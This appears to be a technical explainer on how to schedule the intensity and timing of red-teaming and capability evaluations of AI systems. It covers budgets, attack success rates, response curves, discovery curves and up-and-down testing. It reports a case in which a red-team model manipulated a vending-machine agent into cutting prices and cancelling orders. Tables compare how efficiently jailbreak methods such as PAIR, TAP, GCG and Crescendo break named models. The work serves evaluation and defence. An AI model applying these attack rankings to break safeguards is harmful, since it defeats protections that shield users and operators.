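# Scheduling the Intensity and Timing of Adaptive Red-Teaming and Evaluation of AI Systems

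## What an evaluator has to schedule

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make an AI system misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse, and who can adapt their attempts to the particular system. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes red-teaming by people, by other AI models, and by both together. A capability evaluation instead measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. When the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, a high score is a cause for concern.

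In both kinds of test, the evaluator cannot try everything, and more intensive attempts usually take more resources. A schedule is the rule that sets how intensive each test is, what it targets and when it happens. The choice of schedule affects the results as well as the resources used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the number of attack rounds can significantly change what a red team finds.

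### The terms, with a chatbot and an agent

Suppose an insurer's customer chatbot must never promise a payment that the policy excludes. Such a promise is the *failure* the evaluator is looking for. A tester opens a conversation, asks for an excluded payment and keeps asking. That conversation is one *probe*, a single test with a defined outcome. Its *intensity* is how hard the tester pushes, which the tester can measure in requests, conversation turns or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). If the chatbot makes the promise, the probe is a *hit*. The probe is a *miss* if the conversation ends without a promise but the chatbot would have made one a few turns later or to another tester. Scheduling is difficult largely because a miss gives the same result as a test of a chatbot without this weakness.

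A *campaign* is a series of probes against one version of the system. OpenAI uses the word in nearly the same sense, for "a specifically scoped effort to test a particular AI model or system". If the insurer swaps the underlying model or rewrites its instructions, the next probe belongs to a new campaign. The *budget* is the total the campaign may use, measured in trials, tokens, money or time.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person guiding each step. An agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test of it by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to red-team other models. GPT-Red's three objectives were to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's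 order. Here a probe is one run against the agent, its intensity is the number of attempts or tokens that GPT-Red may use, and a hit is any of those three outcomes. GPT-Red used trial and error on a simulated copy and then achieved all three objectives against the live machine.

In a capability evaluation, a model that completes the dangerous task has produced a hit, and the dangerous capability counts as the "failure", even though the model has succeeded in the ordinary sense.

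Red-teamers most often report the *attack success rate*, or ASR, which is the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. The rate depends on that budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons set unlike quantities side by side, such as a rate that allows one try per case and a rate that counts a case as a success if any of K tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measurement, calculates this chance as 98% for p = 1% and K = 392, so the same attack on the same system could have a reported ASR of 1% with one try per case or 98% with 392.

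An average success rate and a count of the scenarios solved at least once can both be useful. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that OpenAI's flagship model succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average at long hacking scenarios, and at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The average is the better measure of how reliably the model hacks, and the count is the better measure of how many of the attacks it can carry out at all.

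### Four decisions and their notation

Before each probe, the evaluator chooses an intensity, such as one polite request or forty turns of insistence, and a target, which for the insurer's chatbot might be dental work, stolen phones or flood damage. After each result, the evaluator decides whether to continue or stop. Once the campaign is over, somebody has to set the date of the next one, because the result describes one version at one moment. OpenAI lists this among the limits of red-teaming, since risks may change as models evolve. These decisions draw on the same time and money. Pressing harder on dental claims leaves less time for floods, and stopping a campaign early leaves money for a retest.

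Write x for the intensity of a probe, F(x) for the probability that a probe of that intensity produces a hit, c(x) for what it costs, and B for the budget. A campaign of n probes with intensities x₁, …, xₙ then has to satisfy

c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ B.

F is the *response curve*, and its shape has to be measured. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way of sampling. If the insurer starts counting more of the chatbot's statements as promises, F goes up even though the chatbot has not changed.

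When all probes have the same intensity and do not influence one another, the budget buys B/c(x) of them, and the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − F(x))^(B/c(x)).

Stanford AIMS Lab poses a choice between two red teams that illustrates the formula. One has 50 testers who spend an hour each across a wide range of attack types, and the other has 5 experts who spend ten hours each on a single type. Both use 50 hours. Suppose (the percentages here are invented) that a one-hour probe has a 2% chance of a hit. Fifty of them then have a 64% chance of at least one hit. The five long probes do better only if each has more than an 18% chance of a hit, which is the chance of at least one hit from the ten one-hour probes it replaces. That calculation leaves out breadth. Fifty testers cover more kinds of attack, while the experts can find weaknesses that an hour's work would never reach, and the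 Stanford chapter does not rank either team above the other.

### Fixed and adaptive schedules

Under a fixed schedule, the evaluator chooses every target and every intensity before the first probe. Evaluations of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, often work this way. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes the usual practice as testing every item the same number of times, even after the estimate has become precise. Testing a single model on 200 tasks, with 1,000 items per task and five repetitions per item, takes a million calls.

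An adaptive schedule uses the results so far to choose what comes next. Let yᵢ be 1 if probe i was a hit and 0 if it was not. A fixed schedule takes xᵢ₊₁ from a list, whereas an adaptive one computes it as a function of x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, and chooses the target and when to stop in the same way. The evaluator can write that function down before the campaign begins, so an adaptive schedule need not be improvised. Planning in advance matters for credibility, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on objectives and method before collecting data. A preregistered plan can include a rule such as "after two misses, double the number of turns" as easily as a list.

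An attacker can adapt even when the evaluation schedule is fixed. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again, so it adapts within a probe. The schedule would still be fixed if an evaluator gave GPT-Red the same ten scenarios and the same number of tries against every model.

The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that differences between two models' results are easier to interpret when both faced the same probes. This advantage is smaller when the evaluator wants to know what a model can do at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants all models scored the same way but accepts that prompts and settings may have to differ, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. An adaptive schedule moves effort from questions that already have an answer to areas where doubt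 or weakness remains. The resulting sample is skewed towards weak spots, so a plain average of the results can be misleading.

### Finding, estimating and bounding

Whether a schedule is good depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator may want to find a failure of any kind so that engineers can fix it, estimate how often failures occur in use, or support a claim that failures are rarer than some bound, such as one conversation in a thousand.

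Software engineers distinguished testing to repair a system from testing to assess it long before chatbots existed. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls testing that looks for defects debug testing, and testing that measures reliability operational testing. Operational testing depends on drawing tests at random from the pattern of actual use, which debug testing tends to ignore. Engineers who test vehicles, aircraft and other physical systems make a similar distinction. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates searching for a failure from estimating its probability, and ties the estimate to acceptance and certification.

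The insurer's chatbot shows what goes wrong when an evaluator mixes up the aims. Suppose customers ask about ten kinds of claim equally often. The chatbot makes a forbidden promise in 20% of conversations about dental claims and in none about the other nine kinds, so its true failure rate is 2%.

One evaluator remembers that an earlier version was weak on dental claims, tests those first and stops at the first failure. This takes five conversations on average, and twenty are enough in 99% of cases. Few methods find a failure faster, but reading one failure in about five conversations as the chatbot's overall failure rate overstates it by a factor of ten. The result also tends to overstate the failure rate on dental claims. Dividing the one failure by the number of conversations in each campaign gives an average of 40% over many campaigns, twice the true rate, because a campaign that finds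 a failure in its first conversation counts as 100%.

A second evaluator holds ten conversations on each kind of claim, a hundred in all. The expected result is two hits, which gives the correct rate of 2%, but the standard error of 1.3 percentage points is still too large to tell 2% from 1% with any confidence. The plan is also a wasteful way to search, because ninety of the conversations go to claims where there is nothing to find.

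*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that failure-finding methods for autonomous systems tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. Both practices are harmless when an engineer uses the failure to make a repair, but they cause problems when the results are used to report failure rates.

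*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that an evaluator can pursue both aims at once, because estimating the probability of failure well also uncovers failures, including the most likely one. The even-handed campaign against the chatbot partly supports this. It finds the dental weakness 89% of the time, but it uses a hundred conversations where twenty would have been enough. Estimating first seems sensible when probes are cheap and the evaluator has a decent model of what users will send, but it is hard to justify when a single probe costs hundreds of dollars.

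Neither campaign provides enough evidence to show that failures are rare. In the remaining 11% of cases, the hundred conversations produce no hit, and the insurer sees a clean record for a chatbot that fails one customer in fifty. Kaur calculates that an evaluator who wants less than a 5% chance of passing a system with a 1% failure rate needs 299 prompts without a hit, and this number rises in inverse proportion as the failure rate falls. The trials must also be roughly independent. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

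### Less time and dearer probes

In 2026 the budget is tight in both money and time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests frontier models. It has also found that fixed token budgets can understate what agents can do, especially newer ones, so cutting the intensity of each run is a risky way to save. A run that reaches its limit before the hit gives only a lower bound on the effort needed, which statisticians call *censoring*. Pilditch, who works at AISI, says single tasks in some agent benchmarks cost hundreds of dollars, and his tool optstop ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough.

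Time is the harder limit for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It got less time with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days but SecureBio ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the shortage of time to get worse.

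## How the chance of a hit changes with intensity

An evaluator with four days of access has to decide whether another hour on dental claims is worth more than a first hour on flood damage. To compare the two, the evaluator needs the response curve F(x), which depends on the system, the attack, the judge and the unit of intensity.

### Units of intensity

Evaluators count attempts, conversation turns, calls to the tested model, computation or tokens. Each unit leaves out part of the effort.

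The number of attempts is the simplest measure of intensity. The tester sends a request, or a fresh variation of it, up to N times and counts the case as broken if any attempt succeeds. This measure counts a one-line request the same as a ten-page one and doesn't include the work that went into writing either.

Turns are the exchanges within one conversation. Ten turns are not ten independent attempts, because a chatbot's answer to the tenth message can depend on the first nine. Limiting turns also doesn't limit an attacker's total attempts, since the attacker can retry a turn or start a new conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) that unfold over a conversation, therefore limits retries, restarts and total interactions.

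A target call is one response from the tested model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) use target calls as the budget in *Fair ASR* because every attack has to query its target, and a tester can count the queries even when the model's inner workings are secret. Providers also restrict access through rate limits and account suspensions. He and colleagues acknowledge that the unit doesn't account for the length and price of each call or the labour of writing prompts by hand. It also excludes calls to the attacker's own helper models, which they count separately.

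Each call a real attacker makes also gives the operator another chance to notice. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore subtract a penalty from each success. The penalty grows with the square of the number of extra calls and reaches a fifth of the success's value at the full budget. They chose that maximum rather than basing it on a measured detection rate. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises the prompts, the adjusted score was exactly a fifth below the plain success rate on all three models they tested. The runs had used their full twenty steps, so the adjustment does not show how early the hits came.

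*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures every part of an attack in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running a model once takes roughly 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations. The paper adds up the operations used by the tested model, the judge and any attacker model, so very different attacks can be compared on one scale. The total ignores memory, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. He et al. object that outsiders cannot calculate it exactly for a closed model.

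Token budgets are common in tests of agents, where a single attempt may involve hundreds of steps. Token counts reflect how long an attempt is, while counts of attempts or calls do not. But a token from a large model takes more compute to produce than one from a small model, and an agent uses no tokens while it waits an hour for a program to finish.

Measuring effort in queries or in computation can change which attack looks stronger. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With ten queries per request, PAIR broke 75% of the requests, and an attack that picks from eight fixed templates broke 67%. The order flips when effort is measured in computation. The template attack needed 41 trillion operations per request to break half of the requests, while PAIR needed 80 trillion. The third attack, GCG, which uses the model's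 internal weights, broke 52% with ten queries but needed 521 trillion operations per request to break half.

### Comparisons on equal budgets

He and colleagues allowed each of 11 published attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per request. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing, and an automated judge. TAP, an attack that uses a second language model to search for prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Best-of-N, which repeatedly tries random variations, succeeded on 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%.

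On this model, testers should therefore choose TAP if they have five calls per case and Best-of-N if they have a hundred. Against GPT-4o, however, TAP was still far ahead at 100 calls, with 85.0% to Best-of-N's 54.5%.

Attacks that made few calls to the target did better in this comparison than their simplicity would suggest. One set of eight prepared templates broke 90.7% of requests on average across five models, with at most eight calls per request, while TAP averaged 70.3% with up to a hundred. ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls, 3.9 on average, and broke 98.7% of requests. It rewrites prompts repeatedly before sending them, and in a separate test with a limit of 20 target calls, it made nearly 19 calls per request to its own attacker model.

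Zhang and colleagues equalised the judge as well as the budget. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally they counted a hit only if three different judges agreed on it. These are the shares of requests broken on GPT-5:

| Attack | Own budget, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, all three judges |
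|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moves from last place to second only because the other methods' rates fall more. The smaller budget alone lowers CoA's rate by 35 points, since CoA had gained a good deal from its larger search. FITD hardly needs the extra interactions, but it loses most of its hits when the other two judges must also agree. Equalising only the budget would have put FITD first, but it comes last in the final column.

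The same problem arises when comparing models under one attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version given additional safety training. Under PAIR, the original was harder to break with little computation, and the safety-trained version was harder to break with more. By ten queries the original had failed on 98% of requests and the safety-trained version on 75%, so a very short test would have wrongly favoured the original. Under GCG, the additional training made the model easier to break. The safety-trained version failed on 67% of requests and the original on 36%.

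The computation an attack needs also varies by topic. On the safety-trained version, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests. If the insurer's chatbot varies as much between dental and flood claims, a single curve for all claims will give the wrong chance of a hit for both.

When attack intensity is measured in computation, some of the difference between models arises because each query to a larger model takes more computation. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the study is about fifteen times the size of the smallest, and GCG needed twenty times as much computation to succeed on half the requests on it. Part of that increase would occur even if both models gave way after the same number of queries. But GCG's success rate at ten queries also fell, from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on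 the largest, so the larger model does resist GCG better. The template attack's rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

### Repeated attempts on easy and hard cases

If every case has the same chance p of a hit on each try and the tries are independent, the share still unbroken after N attempts is

(1 − p)^N.

A model may comply readily with one request and refuse another. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let p vary between cases according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). When a is well below 1, many cases have a hit rate close to zero.

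To find the share unbroken after N attempts, average (1 − p)^N over that distribution. The density of p is p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where the Beta function B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral is again a Beta function:

share unbroken after N attempts = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

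For large N, the unbroken share is close to C × N^(−a), where C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. When hit rates vary, the share shrinks as a power of N, far more slowly than the exponential decline that occurs when they are all the same.

Take a = 0.5 and b = 50. The average hit rate is 0.5/50.5, or just under 1%.

| Attempts per case | Unbroken if every case has the average rate | Unbroken if rates vary as Beta(0.5, 50) |
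|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 21.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 7.0% |

The two columns agree exactly after one attempt and are nearly the same after ten. After a thousand attempts, more than a fifth of the cases still have had no hit, while an evaluator using the average rate would have expected one in twenty thousand.

The chance of a hit falls as attempts accumulate because the easy cases break early and the hard ones remain, even though no individual case gets harder. After N misses, the hit rates of the surviving cases follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b + N, whose mean is a/(a + b + N). In the example, the next attempt on a case that has survived 100 attempts has a 0.33% chance of a hit. After 1,000 misses, the chance is 0.05%, about a twentieth of the starting chance.

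The usual formula for at least one success in K attempts therefore holds for a single case with a known p, but it is misleading when applied to an average across cases. For an average rate of 1% and 392 attempts, it gives 98%, whereas in the example here 392 attempts per case would break 66% of the cases. If every case had the same 1% rate, about 70 more attempts per case would halve the number of unbroken cases at any stage. With a = 0.5, each halving eventually takes three times as many further attempts per case as the evaluator has already made.

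### Predicting a large budget from a small one

A thousand attempts on each of 159 requests is 159,000 runs, so a method that could predict the result from a tenth of them would save a great deal. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, works in three steps. The evaluator makes n attempts on every request and counts the hits on each. A statistical fit then finds the a and b that make those counts most probable. In the last step the evaluator extrapolates from the success rate at n, written ASR@n, to the rate at a larger budget N:

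ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

Suppose 60% of requests have broken after 100 attempts and the fit gives a = 0.5. The unbroken share at 1,000 attempts is then 40% × (100/1,000)^0.5, or about 13%, so the ASR is about 87%.

Feng and colleagues compared this with a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − k/n)^N, which uses each request's own observed hit rate of k hits in n attempts. If a request has no hits in 100 attempts, the formula gives it zero chance of breaking, however many attempts are made. In the Beta example above, 57.6% of cases have no hit after 100 attempts, so the simpler estimate can predict at most 42.4% broken at 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 78.2%. Pooling all cases into one average rate errs in the opposite direction and predicts that nearly everything breaks.

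The experiments covered twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simpler estimate. In six of the combinations the true rate was above 97%, where any sensible method will do fairly well. On the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points and the simpler estimate's was 17.3, so SABER's advantage also holds where prediction is harder. In its worst miss, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

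The formula also runs backwards, from a target rate to the budget that would reach it. Write τ for the target rate. The required number of attempts is

n × ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/a).

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A small a makes the required budget very large because of the exponent 1/a. Feng and colleagues describe this relationship the other way round in their commentary, which contradicts the formula.

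The shape of the curve matters for ranking attacks as well as for forecasting. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple changes to the letters of a prompt succeeded less often than a trained attacker model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

SABER's extrapolation formula is an approximation for large n, and how large n must be depends on b. Most of the combinations that Feng and colleagues fitted had a below 1 and b below 2, and there the underlying approximation is off by less than about one percentage point from 20 attempts onwards. The Beta example above, with b = 50, lies well outside that range. Starting from the 57.6% unbroken at 100 attempts, the formula predicts 18.2% unbroken at 1,000, but the true share is 21.8%. Feng and colleagues supply a correction that replaces n with n + b + (a − 1)/2 and N with N + b + (a − 1)/2, which brings the prediction to 21.8%. Evaluators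 whose fit gives a large b should use the correction.

A more basic problem is that a Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds, which the results of some attacks contradict. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a very small open model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%, which they attribute to the quality of the prepared prompts and the target's resistance. An evaluator who fitted a Beta curve to the early, rising part of such data would overestimate the number of later hits.

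SABER also assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, which suits random resampling. The assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal or when the turns of a conversation build on each other. The fitted a and b apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests used in the fit, as Feng and colleagues stress, so a new version of the model needs a new fit. They did not test predictions beyond 1,000 attempts.

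The judge's mistakes accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly reports a hit in one response out of a thousand, then after 1,000 attempts per request on a model that never fails, it will have reported at least one hit for 63% of the requests. SABER could predict that figure accurately because it models the attack, the model and the judge as a single process, but the figure would not measure how dangerous the model is. Someone therefore has to check by hand the hits that appear only after many attempts.

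The number of attempts per request often varies in practice. When Feng and colleagues drew this number at random, the errors grew, though SABER was still clearly more accurate than the simpler estimate. An adaptive schedule is a harder test because it gives a request more or fewer attempts depending on what happened earlier.

### Discovery curves for probes that end early

Counting probes that end before a hit as safe understates the risk, while leaving them out overstates it. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they normally handle it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Applied to probes, the estimator goes through the attempts in order and includes each case until the tester stopped trying it.

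Suppose an evaluator plans four attempts on each of ten cases, but technical faults end the testing of three of them early. (These numbers are invented.)

| Attempt | Cases under test | Hits | Share that survives this attempt | Estimated share unbroken | Cases lost to faults afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 67% | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 53% | 1 |
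| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 36% | 0 |

For each attempt, the evaluator estimates the chance that a case unbroken so far will stay unbroken, which is 1 minus the hits divided by the number of cases still under test. The product of these chances is the estimated share of cases still unbroken, and 1 minus that share is the *discovery curve*, which here reaches 64% after four attempts. Counting the three lost cases as safe would have given 5 hits in 10 cases, or 50%, and leaving them out would have given 5 in 7, or 71%.

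The method works only if the lost cases are no different from the rest. This is usually true of cases lost to a software crash. But if an evaluator abandons cases because they look hopeless, the remaining cases are easier than average and the discovery curve comes out too high. This seriously restricts the method's use with adaptive schedules, which drop unpromising cases on purpose.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses discovery curves for agents with tools. Its automated red-teamer tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. Intensity is the number of strategies tried, and a prompt that survived all ten is censored at ten. Because every censored prompt ended at the same point, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of prompts broken so far. The method would be more useful if some runs had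 ended without success after three strategies and others after seven.

Talokar and colleagues compare whole discovery curves by summing each one over all the strategies. They call this sum restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose two agents both end at 60% after ten strategies. The sum is 6 for the first agent if all its hits came with the first strategy, and 0.6 for the second if all its hits came with the tenth. The ordinary ASR is 60% for both, so it doesn't show this difference.

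They also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, from 0 to 100, and kept the best result from all the strategies tried.

| Agent | Single prompt | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

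The single prompt predicts later results poorly. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst score on it but ended in the middle, with a score well below those of two agents that had looked safer. The order is stable from five strategies onwards, and the second five add only three to five points to each agent's score. Five strategies would have been enough to rank these five agents, but measuring how much harm each can do would take more, because the scores were still rising at ten.

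The 176 prompts cover 44 behaviours, with four versions of each. An attack that succeeds on one version is probably more likely to succeed on the others, so the sample contains less information than 176 independent prompts would.

Survival analysis can also compare conditions by their *hazard*, the chance that the next strategy succeeds on a case after all the earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues estimated the hazard for attacks in different languages relative to English, comparing each behaviour only with itself. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times that in English, so the agent was harder to break in Telugu. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times that in English. Of 18 such comparisons, 13 showed no clear difference from English. The researchers had expected languages with little training data to be weak spots,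 as earlier studies of chatbots had found, but this did not hold across these agents.

### Token budgets in capability tests

In a capability test, the tested agent takes the attacker's role, and intensity is how long it may keep working. The evaluator usually sets a token limit and scores every unfinished task as a failure, although these tasks are censored, meaning that the agent might have completed them with more tokens.

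The same token limit lowers some agents' scores more than others'. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older agent solves 30% of a set of tasks within 1 million tokens and then gets stuck, solving no more by 10 million. A newer agent solves 35% within 1 million and 60% within 10 million because it can recover from mistakes. The newer agent leads by 5 percentage points at the lower limit and by 30 at the higher one, so the lower limit hides most of the progress. AISI's finding that fixed token budgets understate newer agents in particular fits this pattern.

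An evaluator can check for the problem with almost no extra work by recording how many tokens each solved task took and plotting the discovery curve against tokens. If the curve is flat over the last half of the budget, a higher limit would probably add little. If it is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, and the evaluator should report it as one. Kaplan–Meier also lets the evaluator combine runs with different limits, but it cannot extend the curve beyond the longest run. Extending it further requires either running the agent with more tokens or fitting a model, which would have the same weaknesses as SABER.

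### Whether pushing harder always helps

When a longer probe contains the shorter one, its cumulative chance of a hit cannot be lower, because a tester who has broken a chatbot by turn 5 has also broken it by turn 10. Measured rates can still be lower for the longer probe by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Crescendo succeeded on 79.3% of requests to GPT-4o with a limit of 10 interactions and 74.2% with a limit of 50. With 159 requests, the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points if the two runs are independent, so chance could easily explain the drop.

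The hazard, which is the chance that one more turn succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, can fall. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with five harmful objectives per model and up to ten rounds per conversation. Four of the 15 conversations produced a hit, three in the first round and one in the second. The other 11 ran for all ten rounds without a hit, so none of the 88 rounds after round 2, out of 115 in total, succeeded. The models' answers also moved towards firm refusal in the later rounds.

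There is only thin evidence that persistence is useless or hardens the target. Eleven conversations without a late hit are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 24% of a hit somewhere in rounds 3 to 10. The Beta model also predicts this pattern when nothing changes within a conversation, because the easy objectives break first and leave the hard ones. A better attacker might also have scored more hits in the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley had trained this one on single prompts, found during development that it tended to lose track of its objective in long conversations, and recorded three rounds in which it refused to attack.

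In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary request, such as one for advice about a dispute at work, and increase the pressure each round by adding a new source of stress, such as a deadline or a conflict of interest. They combine measures of toxic language, unsafe advice and refusal into a robustness index rather than counting hits. They report that robustness declined over successive rounds in the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. They also track the change between rounds to detect both sudden and gradual drops.

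This points in the opposite direction from Owiredu-Ashley's conversations, but the two experiments are hard to compare. A model that has just refused an openly harmful request may stay cautious, whereas a request for advice gives it no such warning. Each of Jamshidi and colleagues' rounds also adds a turn and a new stress, so a decline could come from the length of the conversation, the stress or both.

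Hits can jump suddenly even when the model's answers change gradually. Owiredu-Ashley's judges scored each answer from 1, a firm refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a hit required a score of at least 4. A conversation that climbs from 1 to 3 over eight rounds therefore counts as eight misses, and a 4 in the ninth round looks like a sudden failure. A tester who keeps the scores has a reason to continue when they are climbing, and to stop or try a different approach when they have settled at 1.

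## Choosing the next intensity from the last result

The insurer's evaluator may want to know how long a customer has to insist before the chatbot promises an excluded payment. Fifty conversations at each of five turn limits would trace the response curve, but many of them would use limits at which the chatbot almost never or almost always gives in. The evaluator needs fewer conversations if they choose each limit based on the previous result.

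Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s under the name of *sensitivity testing*, the search for the stimulus level at which a yes-or-no response occurs with a chosen probability. They developed most of their methods for explosives, perception and drug doses. An engineer drops a weight on a sample of explosive to see whether it goes off, and a doctor gives a patient a dose to see whether it does harm. Oron (2007) compares these fields' needs in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*. Perception experiments usually run many trials, all on one person. The first trials of a drug typically have fewer than 40 patients and are meant to find the dose that harms between 20% and 33% of patients. Engineers mostly look for the median, the level at which half of the samples respond.

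In the usual model, every case has a *threshold*, the lowest intensity that produces a hit. F(x) is the share of cases whose threshold is x or lower, and a trial at x shows only whether that case's threshold is x or lower. Each trial therefore provides very little information. Oron calculates that it takes about 100 trials at a single level to estimate its hit rate to within 10 percentage points.

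### The up-and-down rule

W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood published the original up-and-down rule in 1948. It works as follows.

1. Choose a ladder of evenly spaced levels and a level to start from.
2. Run one probe at the current level on a fresh case.
3. After a hit, go down one level. After a miss, go up one level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the planned number of trials.

Each hit lowers the level and each miss raises it. Because hits are more common than misses above the median and less common below it, the trials collect around the median without the evaluator having to know in advance where it is.

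Suppose the evaluator uses turn limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32, starts at 8, and opens a new conversation about a different claim each time. (The results are invented.)

| Trial | Turn limit | Result | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Miss | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | Hit | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Miss | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | Miss | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | Hit | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | Hit | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | Miss | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | Hit | 8 |
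| 9 | 8 | Hit | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | Miss | 8 |

Each limit is double the one below it, so the levels are evenly spaced on a log2 scale, where 4 turns becomes 2, 8 becomes 3, 16 becomes 4 and 32 becomes 5. The average level on this scale is a simple estimate of the median. It leaves out trial 1, because that limit was only the evaluator's guess, and includes the 8 turns due next, because the miss in trial 10 already set that level. The ten values are 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3. Their average is 3.5, which converts back to 2^3.5, or about 11 turns.

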